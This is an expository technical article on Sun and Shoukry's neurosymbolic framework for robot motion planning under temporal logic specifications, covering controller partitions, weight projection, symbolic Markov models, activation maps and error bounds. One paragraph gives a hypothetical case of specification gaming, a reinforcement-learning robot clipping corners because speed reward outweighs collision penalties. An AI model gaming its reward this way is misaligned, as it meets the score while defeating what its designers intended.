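# Sun and Shoukry's neurosymbolic motion and task planning for temporal logic tasks

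## The problem and the work that led to the framework, up to 2021

Sun and Shoukry's framework plans the motion of a mobile robot whose mission is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Xiaowu Sun and Yasser Shoukry, engineers at the University of California, Irvine, released it as a preprint in October 2022, and *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* published a revised version in April 2024. The method first trains a collection of small neural networks, before anyone knows the mission, the obstacles or the robot's exact dynamics, and restricts each one to a narrow, known range of behaviour. Once the mission is known, an algorithm chooses which network steers the robot in each situation, with a bound on the probability of failure. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, call the method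 neurosymbolic because neural networks steer the robot and the algorithm chooses among them using a finite symbolic model of the robot's motion.

### Missions as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from simple facts that hold or fail at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the goal region". It joins them with the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time, among them "eventually", "always" and "until". A mission in this form is a specification. The stock example is the reach-avoid specification, which Sun and Shoukry (2024), in the journal version of *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, write as

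$$\varphi \;=\; \Diamond_{[0,H]}\,(x \in X_{\text{goal}}) \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,H]} \bigwedge_{i=1}^{c} \neg\,(x \in O_i).$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state (for example, its position and heading), $X_{\text{goal}}$ is the goal region, $O_1,\dots,O_c$ are the obstacles and $H$ is a number of time steps. The diamond means "at some step from 0 to $H$" and the box means "at every step from 0 to $H$". The first half is a liveness requirement, that the robot reaches the goal by step $H$, and the second half is a safety requirement, that it avoids the obstacles at every step. The same operators can express order and choice, as in "visit region A, then B or C, and avoid D throughout".

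The framework accepts two fragments of LTL. In bounded LTL, every temporal operator has a window of steps, as in the formula above. Co-safe LTL has no deadlines, but every run that satisfies a co-safe formula begins with a finite sequence of steps that guarantees the formula holds, whatever the robot does afterwards. "Reach A and later reach B" is co-safe. Missions that never end fall outside both fragments. In conference slides from 2021, the roboticist Jana Tumova gives the example of a robot that must patrol offices A and B, which in LTL becomes "always eventually A, and always eventually B". No finite amount of patrolling can establish that the robot will keep doing this. "Never touch an obstacle" is also excluded, because a finite run can refute it but can't confirm it. Bounded LTL can only express the weaker requirement "not before step $H$".

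Sun and Shoukry chose logic because a numerical reward can fail to capture what a designer wants. In reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect more reward, and the designer has to express the whole mission through that reward. An agent can then score well and still miss the designer's intent, which researchers call specification gaming. For example, a robot that earns points for speed and loses a few for each collision may clip corners because the time saved earns more points than the collisions lose. A robot can't offset a violation of a logical formula in this way, because a run either satisfies the formula or doesn't. But the robot can still do the wrong thing if the designer writes the wrong formula.

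### Planning on a grid

Roboticists were planning from temporal formulas by the mid-2000s. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) used model-checking software to find a discrete plan that satisfies the formula, then turned the plan into continuous motion guaranteed to satisfy the formula. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) also accounted for what the robot senses as it moves. Their method automatically generates the controller from a model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and a task. Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) surveyed the field in *Synthesis for Robots*, where they say it offers either a controller that is correct by construction or a proof that the task is impossible.

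Most of these planners work in the same way. The designer divides the robot's continuous state space into a finite grid of cells, which Sun and Shoukry's papers call "abstract states". For each cell, software computes which cells the robot could reach in one move. The result is a finite model, a map of cells with arrows between them. Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks the mission's progress. For "visit A, then B", the three states are nothing done, A visited, and both visited. The automaton is needed because the robot's position doesn't show this progress. A robot in the corridor between the two rooms may or may not have visited A already. Pairing every cell with every automaton state gives the product, and a plan is a path through the product.

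For endless missions like the patrol, planners use a Büchi automaton and look for a lasso-shaped path, which leads into a loop that the robot repeats forever. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that if the product contains no such path, no strategy in the finite model guarantees the mission. Bounded and co-safe formulas are easier because they need only an ordinary finite automaton and a path to a state that marks the mission as accomplished. Where the robot's motion is uncertain, the finite model becomes a Markov decision process, which lists the probability of every possible next cell for each cell and action. The planner then looks for the actions that make the robot most likely to accomplish the mission.

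Grid-based methods need an explicit model of how the robot moves, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Eight intervals per axis make 512 cells for a robot with three state variables, and more than a billion for one with ten. Luo, Kantaros and Zavlanos (2019), in *An Abstraction-Free Method for Multi-Robot Temporal Logic Optimal Control Synthesis*, judged that a grid fine enough to be expressive makes the problem intractable, and they replaced it with sampling. Computing the controller in advance doesn't always help, because a controller from a very large grid can take too much memory to be practical on the robot, according to *A Specification-Guided Framework for Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2021).

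### Learned controllers and their missing guarantees

Neural networks that learn from data have roughly the opposite strengths. They need no explicit equations and scale well to complicated nonlinear dynamics, but ordinary training does not prove that the resulting network is safe or that it will work in an environment it was not trained on. Sun's dissertation, *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes the contrast this way.

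Researchers had tried to add safety at several stages, and Sun and Shoukry (2021) criticized all of these approaches in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*. Some groups shape the reward or add constraints during training, which gives no proof of safety. Others run a verifier on the finished network, which can expose an unsafe controller but can't produce a safe one. A third group restricts the network's commands to a safe set while the robot is running. Sun and Shoukry objected that these methods require heavy computation, suit only certain kinds of controller, or rest on assumptions about the system.

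The gap is wider when the task is new. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many tasks, with different surroundings, goals or robot dynamics, so that it can adapt quickly to one it has never met. Sun and Shoukry call its successes undeniable but point out that nobody can guarantee such an agent will generalise or stay safe, and that its workings are hard to interpret. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) still describes safety as underexplored in earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning.

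Shoukry worked on the wider problem in a National Science Foundation project on high-assurance AI-controlled systems such as self-driving cars and drones. The project ran at Irvine from October 2019 to April 2024, according to CPS-VO's *CAREER* page. His project poster, Shoukry's *CAREER*, lists the 2021 paper among the publications. One motive it gives for the project is that a formally verified system can still fail when the real system differs from the model.

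### Training inside safe partitions

The February 2021 paper uses the fact that ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, are piecewise affine. Each layer multiplies its input $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$ and replaces negative entries with zero, which gives $\max\{Wz+b,\,0\}$. (The last layer usually skips the replacement.) So for any given input, each hidden neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero. As long as that on-off pattern stays the same, the network is a chain of affine maps (linear maps plus constants), so it is affine too. The whole network is therefore a continuous function that splits the state space into finitely many regions and outputs $K_i x + b_i$ on the $i$-th region.

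If the coefficients $(K_i, b_i)$ lie inside a known box for every region that overlaps a given cell, one can bound the network's behavior in that cell without knowing anything else about its weights. Sun and Shoukry therefore divided the space of coefficients into a second grid. Each box of this grid is a controller partition, a set of similar affine controllers. For a wheeled robot with three state variables and one steering input, the coefficient space has four dimensions, for three gains and one offset.

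The next step is to compute which cells the robot can reach from each cell under each controller partition. For a cell $q$ and a partition $\mathcal P$, the set of possible next states is

$$\mathrm{Post}(q,\mathcal P) = \{\, f(x, K(x)) \;:\; x \in q,\; K \in \mathcal P \,\},$$

where $f$ is the model of the robot and $K(x)$ is the command that an affine controller with coefficients $K$ gives in state $x$. The set covers every starting point in the cell and every controller in the partition. Computing it exactly is impractical for nonlinear robots, so reachability software computes a larger set that certainly contains it. An arrow with the label $\mathcal P$ then goes from $q$ to every cell that the larger set touches.

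The method uses this graph to work backwards from the obstacles. It first marks a cell as unsafe if every partition has an arrow from that cell to an obstacle. It then adds any cell where every partition has an arrow into the current unsafe set, and repeats this step until no more cells are added. In each remaining cell, it keeps only the partitions whose arrows all lead to remaining cells.

Sun and Shoukry illustrate this with three cells, an obstacle, a goal and two partitions:

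| Cell | Under $\mathcal P_1$ | Under $\mathcal P_2$ | Partitions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | stays safe | can hit the obstacle | $\mathcal P_1$ |
| $q_2$ | stays safe | stays safe | $\mathcal P_1$, $\mathcal P_2$ |
| $q_3$ | can hit the obstacle | can hit the obstacle | none |

The third cell is unsafe, so the guarantee covers only robots that start in $q_1$ or $q_2$, and both are assigned $\mathcal P_1$. The repetition matters even in this small example, because if $\mathcal P_1$ could have carried the robot from $q_1$ into $q_3$, the second round would have removed $q_1$ as well, although $q_3$ is not itself an obstacle.

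In the last step, training, each safe cell gets its own small "local network", which learns by imitating an expert controller or by reinforcement learning. A "weight projection" corrects the network's output-layer weights so that its coefficients lie in the partition assigned to the cell. Fixed switching logic then joins the local networks into one large network, in which only the local network for the robot's current cell has any effect.

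### Why safety came for free and the goal did not

A robot that starts in a safe cell stays safe however badly the training goes. It moves under an affine controller from that cell's partition, so its next state lies in the computed set, and every cell that set touches is also safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Enlarging the set preserves the guarantee because the enlarged set still contains every state the robot could reach next. However, it may also touch an obstacle that the robot could never hit, in which case the method loses usable space by discarding a partition or a whole cell unnecessarily.

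The enlargement helps guarantee safety, but not reaching the goal. An arrow from a cell towards the goal means at most that some state in the cell can get there under some controller in the partition. Other states may not, and the trained network may use other controllers from the same partition. Sun and Shoukry therefore ranked the safe partitions by the volume of the part of the cell from which at least one controller makes progress towards the goal, and they assigned the highest-ranked partition.

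After training, a verifier must still confirm that each local network takes every state in its cell to a cell nearer the goal. If all the networks pass, the robot reaches the goal, because each step brings it at least one cell closer. If one fails, the engineer can retrain only that network or try the next partition on the list. Neither option puts the robot's safety at risk.

### Tests in simulation and on a small car

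Sun and Shoukry simulated a wheeled robot in two workspaces, each an area with obstacles and a goal. They used 552 cells for the first and 904 for the second, with 160 controller partitions in both. Each local network had one hidden layer of four neurons and learned from a conventional optimising controller. A single projection at the end of training was enough. Training all the local networks took about eight minutes for the first workspace and twelve for the second. Every trajectory they plotted avoided the obstacles and reached the goal, even from starting points chosen to be close to obstacles or facing them.

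They also trained ordinary networks on the same data by plain imitation, the largest with three layers of 128 neurons. For each network, they found a starting point that led to a collision. Because they searched for failures, the result doesn't show how often such collisions happen, but it does show that a low training error doesn't guarantee safety. The physical test used PiCar, a small vehicle with an onboard Raspberry Pi computer, and a motion-capture system to track it. The reachability computation included an allowance for errors in the model. The only reported result for the car is that it drove several loops of a race track without breaking the safety requirement.

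Computing time still grew with the size of the grid, as it had in earlier methods. Sun and Shoukry describe it as linear in the number of cells and in the number of partitions. Their timings support this for partitions, but when they doubled the number of cells in the first workspace, the time to build the graph roughly quadrupled, from 82 to 333 seconds, as one would expect from comparing every reachable set with every cell. In a separate test on a simple linear system, the number of cells rose from 69 in two dimensions to 17,664 in ten, and the ten-dimensional graph took about 2.7 hours to build. The number of cells only doubled with each added dimension, as if each new axis had just two intervals, and it would grow faster with more intervals per axis.

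### From one workspace to unseen ones

The more serious limitation for a robot that has to work in new places was that the obstacles and the goal went into the calculation before training began. Moving an obstacle could therefore change the safe partitions and require new networks. Sun and Shoukry named meta-learning, with the same finite model used for different tasks, as a direction for future research.

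They took it up within months, together with Wael Fatnassi and Ulices Santa Cruz. In *Provably Safe Model-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Fatnassi and colleagues (2021) trained a set of networks before the task was specified. Once the obstacles and the goal are known, their method selects a subset of the networks and composes them into the final controller. The finite model still covers the robot's behaviour under all possible network weights, and is now used in both training and selection. They tested the method on a wheeled robot in cluttered environments absent from the training data, and presented the work at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in Austin in December 2021.

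The conference paper dealt with unseen workspaces, but Sun and Shoukry later wrote that it aimed only for collision-free trajectories. It could not handle general temporal logic formulas, such as one for the mission "visit A, then B or C". The trials on a real vehicle and the comparisons with meta-reinforcement learning algorithms came only with the later framework.

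## The 2022 framework: training a library of networks and choosing among them

The October 2022 framework does most of its training before anyone knows the task. Sun and Shoukry describe a task by four items,

$$\mathcal T = (g,\ \varphi,\ \mathcal W,\ X_0),$$

where $\varphi$ is the specification, $\mathcal W$ is the workspace with its obstacles and goals, $X_0$ is the set of states the robot may start from, and $g$ is the model error, the gap between the real robot and the simulator. All four arrive only at runtime. During training, the engineer has a nominal model $f$ of the robot, the range of possible states, the range of possible commands and a bounded set of affine controllers to choose from. The nominal model doesn't have to be a set of equations, and a simulator will do. Once the task arrives, the aim is a planner that satisfies $\varphi$ with at least a chosen probability $p$ from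 every state in $X_0$.

In the preprint, Sun and Shoukry also wanted the planner to minimise a cost, such as the energy the robot uses, but this cost plays no part in choosing the networks. In the 2024 version, they dropped it from the problem statement and kept it only as part of the training reward.

The model error comes from a Gaussian process, a regression method that fits a function to data and returns both a best estimate and a variance for every input. Here the inputs are the robot's state $x$ and command $u$. The estimate $\mu_g(x,u)$ is a correction to the simulator's prediction, and the variance $\sigma_g^2(x,u)$ describes the remaining uncertainty. The probability that the next state $x'$ falls in a region $A$ is then

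$$\Pr(x' \in A \mid x,u) = \int_A \mathcal N\big(dx' \mid f(x,u)+\mu_g(x,u),\ \sigma_g^2(x,u)\big),$$

the area over $A$ of a bell curve centred on the corrected prediction. (The preprint has $f$ outside the integral, which adds a position to a probability. Sun's dissertation, *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems*, has the correct form.) One library can therefore serve several robots that behave roughly like the same simulator. The engineer supplies a new correction for each robot and keeps the networks.

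### One network for every cell and partition

Training starts from the same two grids as the 2021 method, with $N$ cells and $M$ controller partitions. In 2021, Sun and Shoukry used the obstacles and the goal to choose a partition for each cell. The new method trains without that information, so its basic version trains one local network for every combination of cell and partition, $N \times M$ in all. The grids of the first 2021 workspace, with 552 cells and 160 partitions, would require 88,320 networks.

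Each network learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a controller by trial and error while limiting how much each update changes its behaviour. The reward for giving command $u$ in state $x$ is

$$r(x,u) = -w_1\,c(x,u) - w_2\,\lVert u-\kappa(x)\rVert .$$

The user chooses the cost $c$, which could be the energy $\lVert u\rVert^2$ or the distance from an expert's command. The second term penalises commands that differ from those of $\kappa$, the affine controller at the centre of the partition. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive.

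With this reward, a local network learns a low-cost way to drive that resembles one particular affine controller. The reward includes no goal or obstacles, so the network doesn't learn any part of a mission. If $w_1$ were zero, the best possible network would reproduce $\kappa$, and the engineer could use $\kappa$ itself without any training. The networks are useful because they can lower the cost within a partition.

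### Projecting a network into its partition

The reward encourages a network to stay in its partition but can't guarantee it. Sun and Shoukry's "formal training" therefore alternates ordinary training updates with the weight projection from their 2021 method.

The projection changes only the output layer. If $h(x)$ stands for all the hidden layers together, the network computes $Wh(x)+b$, and the projection replaces $W$ and $b$ with new values $\widehat W$ and $\widehat b$. The hidden layers alone determine which neurons are on in a given state. The borders between the linear regions therefore stay where they are, and only the affine function inside each region changes. On region $i$, the hidden layers are themselves affine, $h(x)=A_i x+d_i$, so the new network computes

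$$\widehat W A_i\,x + (\widehat W d_i + \widehat b).$$

These coefficients depend linearly on the new weights. The network belongs to its partition if the coefficients lie inside the partition's box for every region that overlaps the cell. This condition is a set of linear inequalities in those weights.

Many choices of weights may satisfy the inequalities, and Sun and Shoukry want the one that changes the network's commands least, judged by the worst case in the cell. Instead of minimising this worst case directly, they minimise an upper bound on it:

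$$\max_{x\in q}\big\lVert \Delta W\,h(x)+\Delta b\big\rVert_1 \;\le\; \max_{x\in V}\ \sum_{i,j}|\Delta W_{ij}|\,h_j(x)+\sum_i|\Delta b_i| .$$

Here $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ are the changes to the weights, and $V$ is the set of corners of the pieces formed when the linear regions divide the cell $q$. The inequality holds because the outputs $h_j(x)$ of a ReLU layer are never negative. Checking the corners is enough because an affine function on such a piece is largest at a corner. Adding a variable for each absolute value and one for the maximum turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

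Listing the linear regions can be the harder part. Algorithms can do it in polynomial time for shallow networks and some special designs, but possibly not for networks in general. Small local networks have few regions. A network with three state variables as input and one hidden layer of four neurons, as in the 2021 simulations, has at most 15.

A one-dimensional example, which is not from Sun and Shoukry's papers, shows how the projection works. The state is a single number $x$, the cell is the interval $[1,2]$ and the trained network is

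$$u = 1.5\max(x,0)+0.2 .$$

The partition allows slopes from 0.5 to 1 and offsets from 0 to 0.5. Since $x$ is positive throughout the cell, the cell lies in one linear region, where the slope of 1.5 is too steep. The bound is largest at the corner $x=2$, where it equals $2|\Delta W|+|\Delta b|$. The slope has to fall by at least 0.5, and changing the offset would only increase the bound, so the linear program returns slope 1 and offset 0.2. The command changes most at $x=2$, where it falls from 3.2 to 2.2.

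An offset of 0.5 would have been better. The command at $x=2$ would then be 2.5, so the largest change would be 0.7. The linear program does not find this solution because the bound adds the sizes of the two changes, even when they partly cancel. Sun and Shoukry write that the projection modifies the weights "as little as possible", but it minimises the bound rather than the true change in the commands.

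The linear program can also have no solution. For example, if the hidden neuron computed $\max(x-1.5,\,0)$, the output would be flat on the left half of the cell for any choice of output weights, so the slope there could never reach 0.5. Sun and Shoukry prove that a network lies in its partition if its output weights solve the program, so the result applies only when a solution exists.

### A symbolic model built from centres

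Because each network stays in a known partition, the planner can treat the partition as an action and ignore the network's individual weights. Once the task arrives, software builds the symbolic model, a Markov decision process whose states are the cells and whose actions are the partitions. The probability of moving from cell $q$ to cell $q'$ under partition $\mathcal P$ is

$$\hat t(q'\mid q,\mathcal P)=\Pr\big(x'\in q' \mid z,\ \kappa(z)\big),$$

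where $z$ is the centre of $q$ and $\kappa$ is the controller at the centre of $\mathcal P$. The 2021 graph covered every state in the cell and every controller in the partition. The new model uses one state and one controller for each pair, which makes its probabilities approximate, so any guarantee for the real robot also needs a bound on the error.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the simulator predicts that the robot moves from $x$ to $x+u$. The Gaussian process gives a correction of $-0.375$ and a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere. The partition's central controller has slope 0.75 and offset 0.25, so its command at the centre of the cell, $x=1.5$, is 1.375. The corrected prediction is $1.5+1.375-0.375=2.5$. Under a normal distribution centred there, the robot lands in $[2,3]$ with probability 0.683, stays in $[1,2]$ with probability 0.157, and overshoots into $[3,4]$ with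 probability 0.157.

As in earlier grid-based planners, the product model pairs every cell $q$ with every state $s$ of the specification's automaton. Each cell has a label listing the facts true there, such as "in the goal region". When the robot enters a cell $q'$, the automaton reads that cell's label and moves from $s$ to a new state $\delta(s,q')$. Obstacles and goals affect the model only through these labels, so moving an obstacle leaves the probabilities $\hat t$ unchanged. However, a single label can't describe a cell that an obstacle only partly covers, and the engineer first lays the grid without knowing where the obstacles will be.

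### Choosing networks backwards from the deadline

The planner now looks for the partition that gives the best chance of success in each situation. Let $\hat V_k(q,s)$ be the highest probability of accomplishing the mission between step $k$ and the final step $H$, starting from cell $q$ and automaton state $s$. At step $H$ this is 1 if $s$ marks the mission as accomplished and 0 otherwise. Dynamic programming then works backwards one step at a time. For every automaton state $s$ in which the mission is still unfinished,

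$$\hat Q_k(q,s,\mathcal P)=\sum_{q'}\hat t(q'\mid q,\mathcal P)\ \hat V_{k+1}\big(q',\delta(s,q')\big),\qquad \hat V_k(q,s)=\max_{\mathcal P}\hat Q_k(q,s,\mathcal P).$$

If the mission is already accomplished, both values are 1. A co-safe formula has no deadline, but the recursion must run for a set number of steps $H$, so it computes the probability of success within $H$ steps.

Suppose the robot in the example must reach $[2,3]$ without first touching an obstacle in $[3,4]$. It has a second partition, $\mathcal P_2$, with the same slopes as the first, $\mathcal P_1$, but offsets from $-0.5$ to 0. The central controller of $\mathcal P_2$ moves the robot less far, and the corrected prediction of its position is 2.0. The robot then lands in $[1,2]$ or $[2,3]$ with probability 0.477 each, and hits the obstacle with probability 0.023.

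With one step left, $\mathcal P_1$ is better, because it reaches the goal with probability 0.683 and $\mathcal P_2$ with probability 0.477. With two steps left, a robot that stays in $[1,2]$ can try again and succeeds with probability 0.683. The two values are now

$$\hat Q(\mathcal P_1)=0.683+0.157\times0.683\approx0.790,\qquad \hat Q(\mathcal P_2)=0.477+0.477\times0.683\approx0.803,$$

and $\mathcal P_2$ is slightly better. (The other cells add almost nothing.) With three steps left, its lead grows to 0.87 against 0.81. A robot that falls short can make up for it later, but one that hits the obstacle has failed, so the shorter move pays off when there is time for another attempt.

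The recursion produces the activation map. For every step $k$, cell $q$ and automaton state $s$, the map gives the partition with the highest $\hat Q_k$, and so one local network from the library. At each step the robot finds its cell, looks up the network and carries out the network's command. It then observes its new state and updates the automaton.

The automaton state gives the planner a memory that an ordinary network controller lacks. In the mission "visit A, then B", a single network whose only input is the robot's current state must give the same command at a given point in the corridor before and after the robot visits A, however it is trained. The activation map can assign a different local network to each case. Sun and Shoukry conclude that a single network of this kind can't, in general, satisfy bounded or co-safe LTL formulas.

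The activation map also makes the planner easier to interpret. The weights of a local network mean little to a human reader, but the map shows which set of affine controllers the robot will use in each cell and at each stage of the mission.

### Three tasks with the same twelve networks

Sun and Shoukry illustrate the framework with a robot in a two-dimensional workspace. They use six cells, $q_1$ to $q_6$, and two controller partitions, so the library contains twelve local networks. After training, the robot receives three tasks:

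| Task | Goal | Deadline | Cell to avoid | Transitions between cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal T_1$ | $q_6$ | 3 steps | $q_4$ | first pattern |
| $\mathcal T_2$ | $q_5$ | 4 steps | $q_3$ | same as in $\mathcal T_1$ |
| $\mathcal T_3$ | $q_5$ | 3 steps | $q_3$ | different, because the dynamics differ |

For simplicity, every transition has probability 1, so each partition takes the robot from a given cell to one known cell. The recursion then only has to find a path that reaches the goal in time and avoids the forbidden cell. In $\mathcal T_1$, for example, it selects the network for $\mathcal P_1$ whenever the robot is in $q_1$.

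The change from $\mathcal T_1$ to $\mathcal T_2$ affects only the mission and the workspace, so both use the same model of the robot's motion. For $\mathcal T_3$, software has to recompute the transitions because the robot responds differently to its commands. In all three cases the selected networks satisfy the specification, and none of the twelve needs further training. Even if the robot always used the same network in a given cell, the library would allow $2^6=64$ different planners. Each new task still needs its own run of the recursion.

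### Saving time on training and planning

Training a full library and computing a full symbolic model can take a long time, so Sun and Shoukry propose three ways to reduce the work. The first is to train only part of the library. The engineer chooses some example tasks, runs the selection procedure on each, and trains only the networks used in the resulting activation maps.

If a later task needs a missing network, the robot copies the nearest one and fine-tunes it. The distance between two networks is a weighted sum of the distance between the centres of their cells and the distance between the centres of their partitions. Fine-tuning takes only a few rounds of PPO, and a final weight projection puts the new network in the right partition. The robot does this as it moves, and only when it is about to use the missing network.

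This approach assumes that what the robot must do in each part of a new task resembles what it did in that part of some example task, though different parts may resemble different examples. Sun and Shoukry contrast this with meta-reinforcement learning, which commonly assumes that a single training task is a good match for the whole new task. They argue that their method therefore needs less variety in its training tasks.

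A second shortcut uses expert demonstrations to reduce the number of transition probabilities to compute. The method trains an ordinary network to imitate the demonstrations and evaluates its command at the centre of each cell. It then computes transitions only for the $I$ partitions whose central controllers give the commands most similar to the network's. The imitating network never drives the robot, so its mistakes are not dangerous in themselves. However, the recursion can choose only from these partitions, so the best probability it finds may be lower than with the full model. The demonstrations must also show the new task, so someone must already be able to perform it.

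Sun and Shoukry's third proposal is a procedure for choosing the grid. It starts with a coarse grid and computes the probability of success from every starting cell. If the lowest probability is below the target $p$, the procedure halves the width of the cells and partitions, doubles $I$ and tries again. Once the lowest probability reaches $p$, it fine-tunes any missing networks.

Each halving greatly increases the computation. For a robot with three state variables and one command, it multiplies the number of cells by 8 and the number of partitions by 16, so the number of pairs grows 128-fold. With the shortlist from the demonstrations, the number of pairs that need transition probabilities grows only 16-fold. The procedure stops only when the symbolic model's probability reaches $p$, so it never ends if the robot's motion is too uncertain for any controller to reach that target. Even when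 it ends, the real robot's probability can differ from the symbolic model's.

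## The correctness guarantees and how they were restated in 2024

The planner's probabilities of success belong to the symbolic model, in which the robot always sits at the centre of a cell and follows the central controller of a partition. The real robot can be anywhere in the cell, and it follows a trained network. Theorem V.1 of Sun and Shoukry limits the difference this makes. For every starting state $x$ in a cell $q$, and every initial automaton state $s$,

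$$\Big|\Pr(\xi\models\varphi)-\hat V_0(q,s)\Big|\ \le\ H\,Z\,\Delta .$$

Here $\xi$ is the real robot's trajectory under the selected networks, and $\xi\models\varphi$ means that it satisfies the specification. $H$ is the number of steps, $Z$ is the number of automaton states, and $\Delta$ is the largest error that one step can add in any cell $i$:

$$\Delta=\max_i\Big[(\Lambda_i+B_iL_i)\,\eta_q+B_iR\,\eta_{\mathcal P}\sqrt{m(n+1)}\Big].$$

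| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\eta_q$, $\eta_{\mathcal P}$ | width of a cell, width of a controller partition |
| $\Lambda_i$ | how fast the distribution of the next state changes as the current state changes, for a fixed command |
| $B_i$ | how fast that distribution changes as the command changes |
| $L_i$ | how fast a local network's command changes across the cell |
| $R$ | the largest norm of any state |
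| $n$, $m$ | number of state variables, number of commands |

$\Lambda_i$, $B_i$ and $L_i$ are Lipschitz constants, meaning upper limits on a rate of change. Every term of $\Delta$ contains a grid width, so the bound shrinks towards zero as both grids become finer.

The theorem is about the accuracy of the planner's forecast and doesn't guarantee success. If the goal is unreachable, $\hat V_0$ is close to zero and the theorem still holds.

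### How the error builds up

The proof works backwards from the deadline, step $H$, as the recursion itself does. The error is zero at step $H$ because the true and computed values are both 1 if the mission is accomplished and 0 if it isn't. Each earlier step adds two errors, one from representing the cell by its centre and one from representing the partition by its centre.

If the robot is away from the centre of its cell, its next state has a different distribution than at the centre (the $\Lambda_i$ term), and the network also gives a different command (the $B_iL_i$ term). Even at the centre, the network's command can differ from the central controller's by at most $R\,\eta_{\mathcal P}\sqrt{m(n+1)}$, because both have coefficients in the same partition. $B_i$ converts this difference into a change of probability. The error from later steps carries over without growing, because it is averaged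 over the possible next states.

The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows how large these errors can be when the grid is coarse. The robot is in the cell $[1,2]$ with one step left. It must land in $[2,3]$ and avoid the obstacle in $[3,4]$. The planner's value for $\mathcal P_1$ is 0.683. The projected network, with slope 1 and offset 0.2, drives the robot further than the central controller does. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.587 from the centre of the cell and 0.05 from the right-hand edge, where it hits the obstacle with probability 0.59.

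The factor $Z$ is unnecessary. Sun and Shoukry sum the error over all $Z$ possible next automaton states and allow the full error for each. But the automaton is deterministic, so the label of the robot's next state fixes the next automaton state, and all other terms of the sum are zero. Keeping only the non-zero term gives the bound $H\Delta$, with no other change to the proof. The next automaton state is also fixed in the product construction in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014), although that automaton reads the label of the current state. The standard bound in the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) has no such factor either. It is the product of the horizon, the cell size, a Lipschitz constant and the volume of the state space.

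### The best possible controller and the target probability

Theorem V.2 compares the planner with the controller $\mathcal C^*$ that has the highest probability of satisfying the formula, whether or not it is a neural network:

$$\Big|\Pr(\xi\models\varphi)-\Pr(\xi_{\mathcal C^*}\models\varphi)\Big|\ \le\ HZ(\Delta+\Delta^*),$$

$$\Delta^*=\max_i\Big[(\Lambda_i+B_iK_{\max})\,\eta_q+2B_iR\,\eta_{\mathcal P}\sqrt{m(n+1)}\Big],$$

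where $K_{\max}$ is the largest norm of the controller coefficients. Nobody has to compute $\mathcal C^*$, which would be prohibitively hard. The proof goes through the symbolic model. Theorem V.1 bounds the distance from the planner to the model, and a similar induction, whose details Sun and Shoukry skip, bounds the distance from the model to $\mathcal C^*$.

As stated, the theorem needs another condition, which is that the set of affine controllers must be wide enough to produce the best commands, at least approximately. $\mathcal C^*$ may use any command the robot can carry out, but the library contains only networks whose coefficients lie in a bounded set. In the one-dimensional example, the two partitions can only produce commands between 0.25 and 2 at the centre of the cell. If the goal were to the left, the best controller would give a negative command, and the library could not match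 it however fine the grids were. The shortlist of partitions drawn from expert demonstrations can also put the planner far below the optimum if it leaves out a good partition. Theorem V.1 still holds in that case, because the value is still correct for the networks chosen. Sun and Shoukry nevertheless write that their shortcuts maintain the same guarantees.

Corollary VI.1 applies Theorem V.1 to the procedure that refines the grids until the symbolic model's probability reaches the target $p$. The real robot then succeeds with probability at least $p-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon=HZ\Delta$, but the original problem requires probability $p$. To guarantee $p$, the procedure would have to compute $\varepsilon$ and continue until the model's probability reached $p+\varepsilon$. Other tools do compute such errors. The one in *StocHy* (2019), for example, can split the cells with the largest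 local errors until the error of the whole model falls to a chosen level.

### How small the cells would have to be

Neither version of the paper evaluates the bound for any experiment. The arithmetic below, which is not Sun and Shoukry's, gives an idea of the bound's size.

Suppose the robot moves from $x$ to $x+u$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the starting point shifts by a small distance $d$, the bell curve also shifts by $d$. Its peak has height $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the distribution gains an area of about $d/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ on one side and loses the same area on the other. $\Lambda_i$ is therefore at least $2/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.8/\sigma$. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* gives the same constant for linear systems with Gaussian noise.

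One of the simulated trajectories is 35 steps long, so take $H=35$. A reach-avoid mission can be unfinished, accomplished or failed, so $Z=3$. The state term alone then makes the bound at least

$$35\times3\times0.8\,\frac{\eta_q}{\sigma}\approx 84\,\frac{\eta_q}{\sigma}.$$

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if the cells are narrower than about $0.012\,\sigma$. With 10 cm of noise, that width is 1.2 mm, and a room five metres square would need more than 17 million cells for the robot's position alone.

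The grids in the papers are far coarser than this. The finest grid in the 2024 test of grid size has 4,096 cells, or 16 on each of three axes. With 16 intervals per axis and a 35-step mission, the bound falls below 1 only if the whole workspace is narrower than $0.19\,\sigma$. In a workspace that narrow, the noise in a single step would usually push the robot outside.

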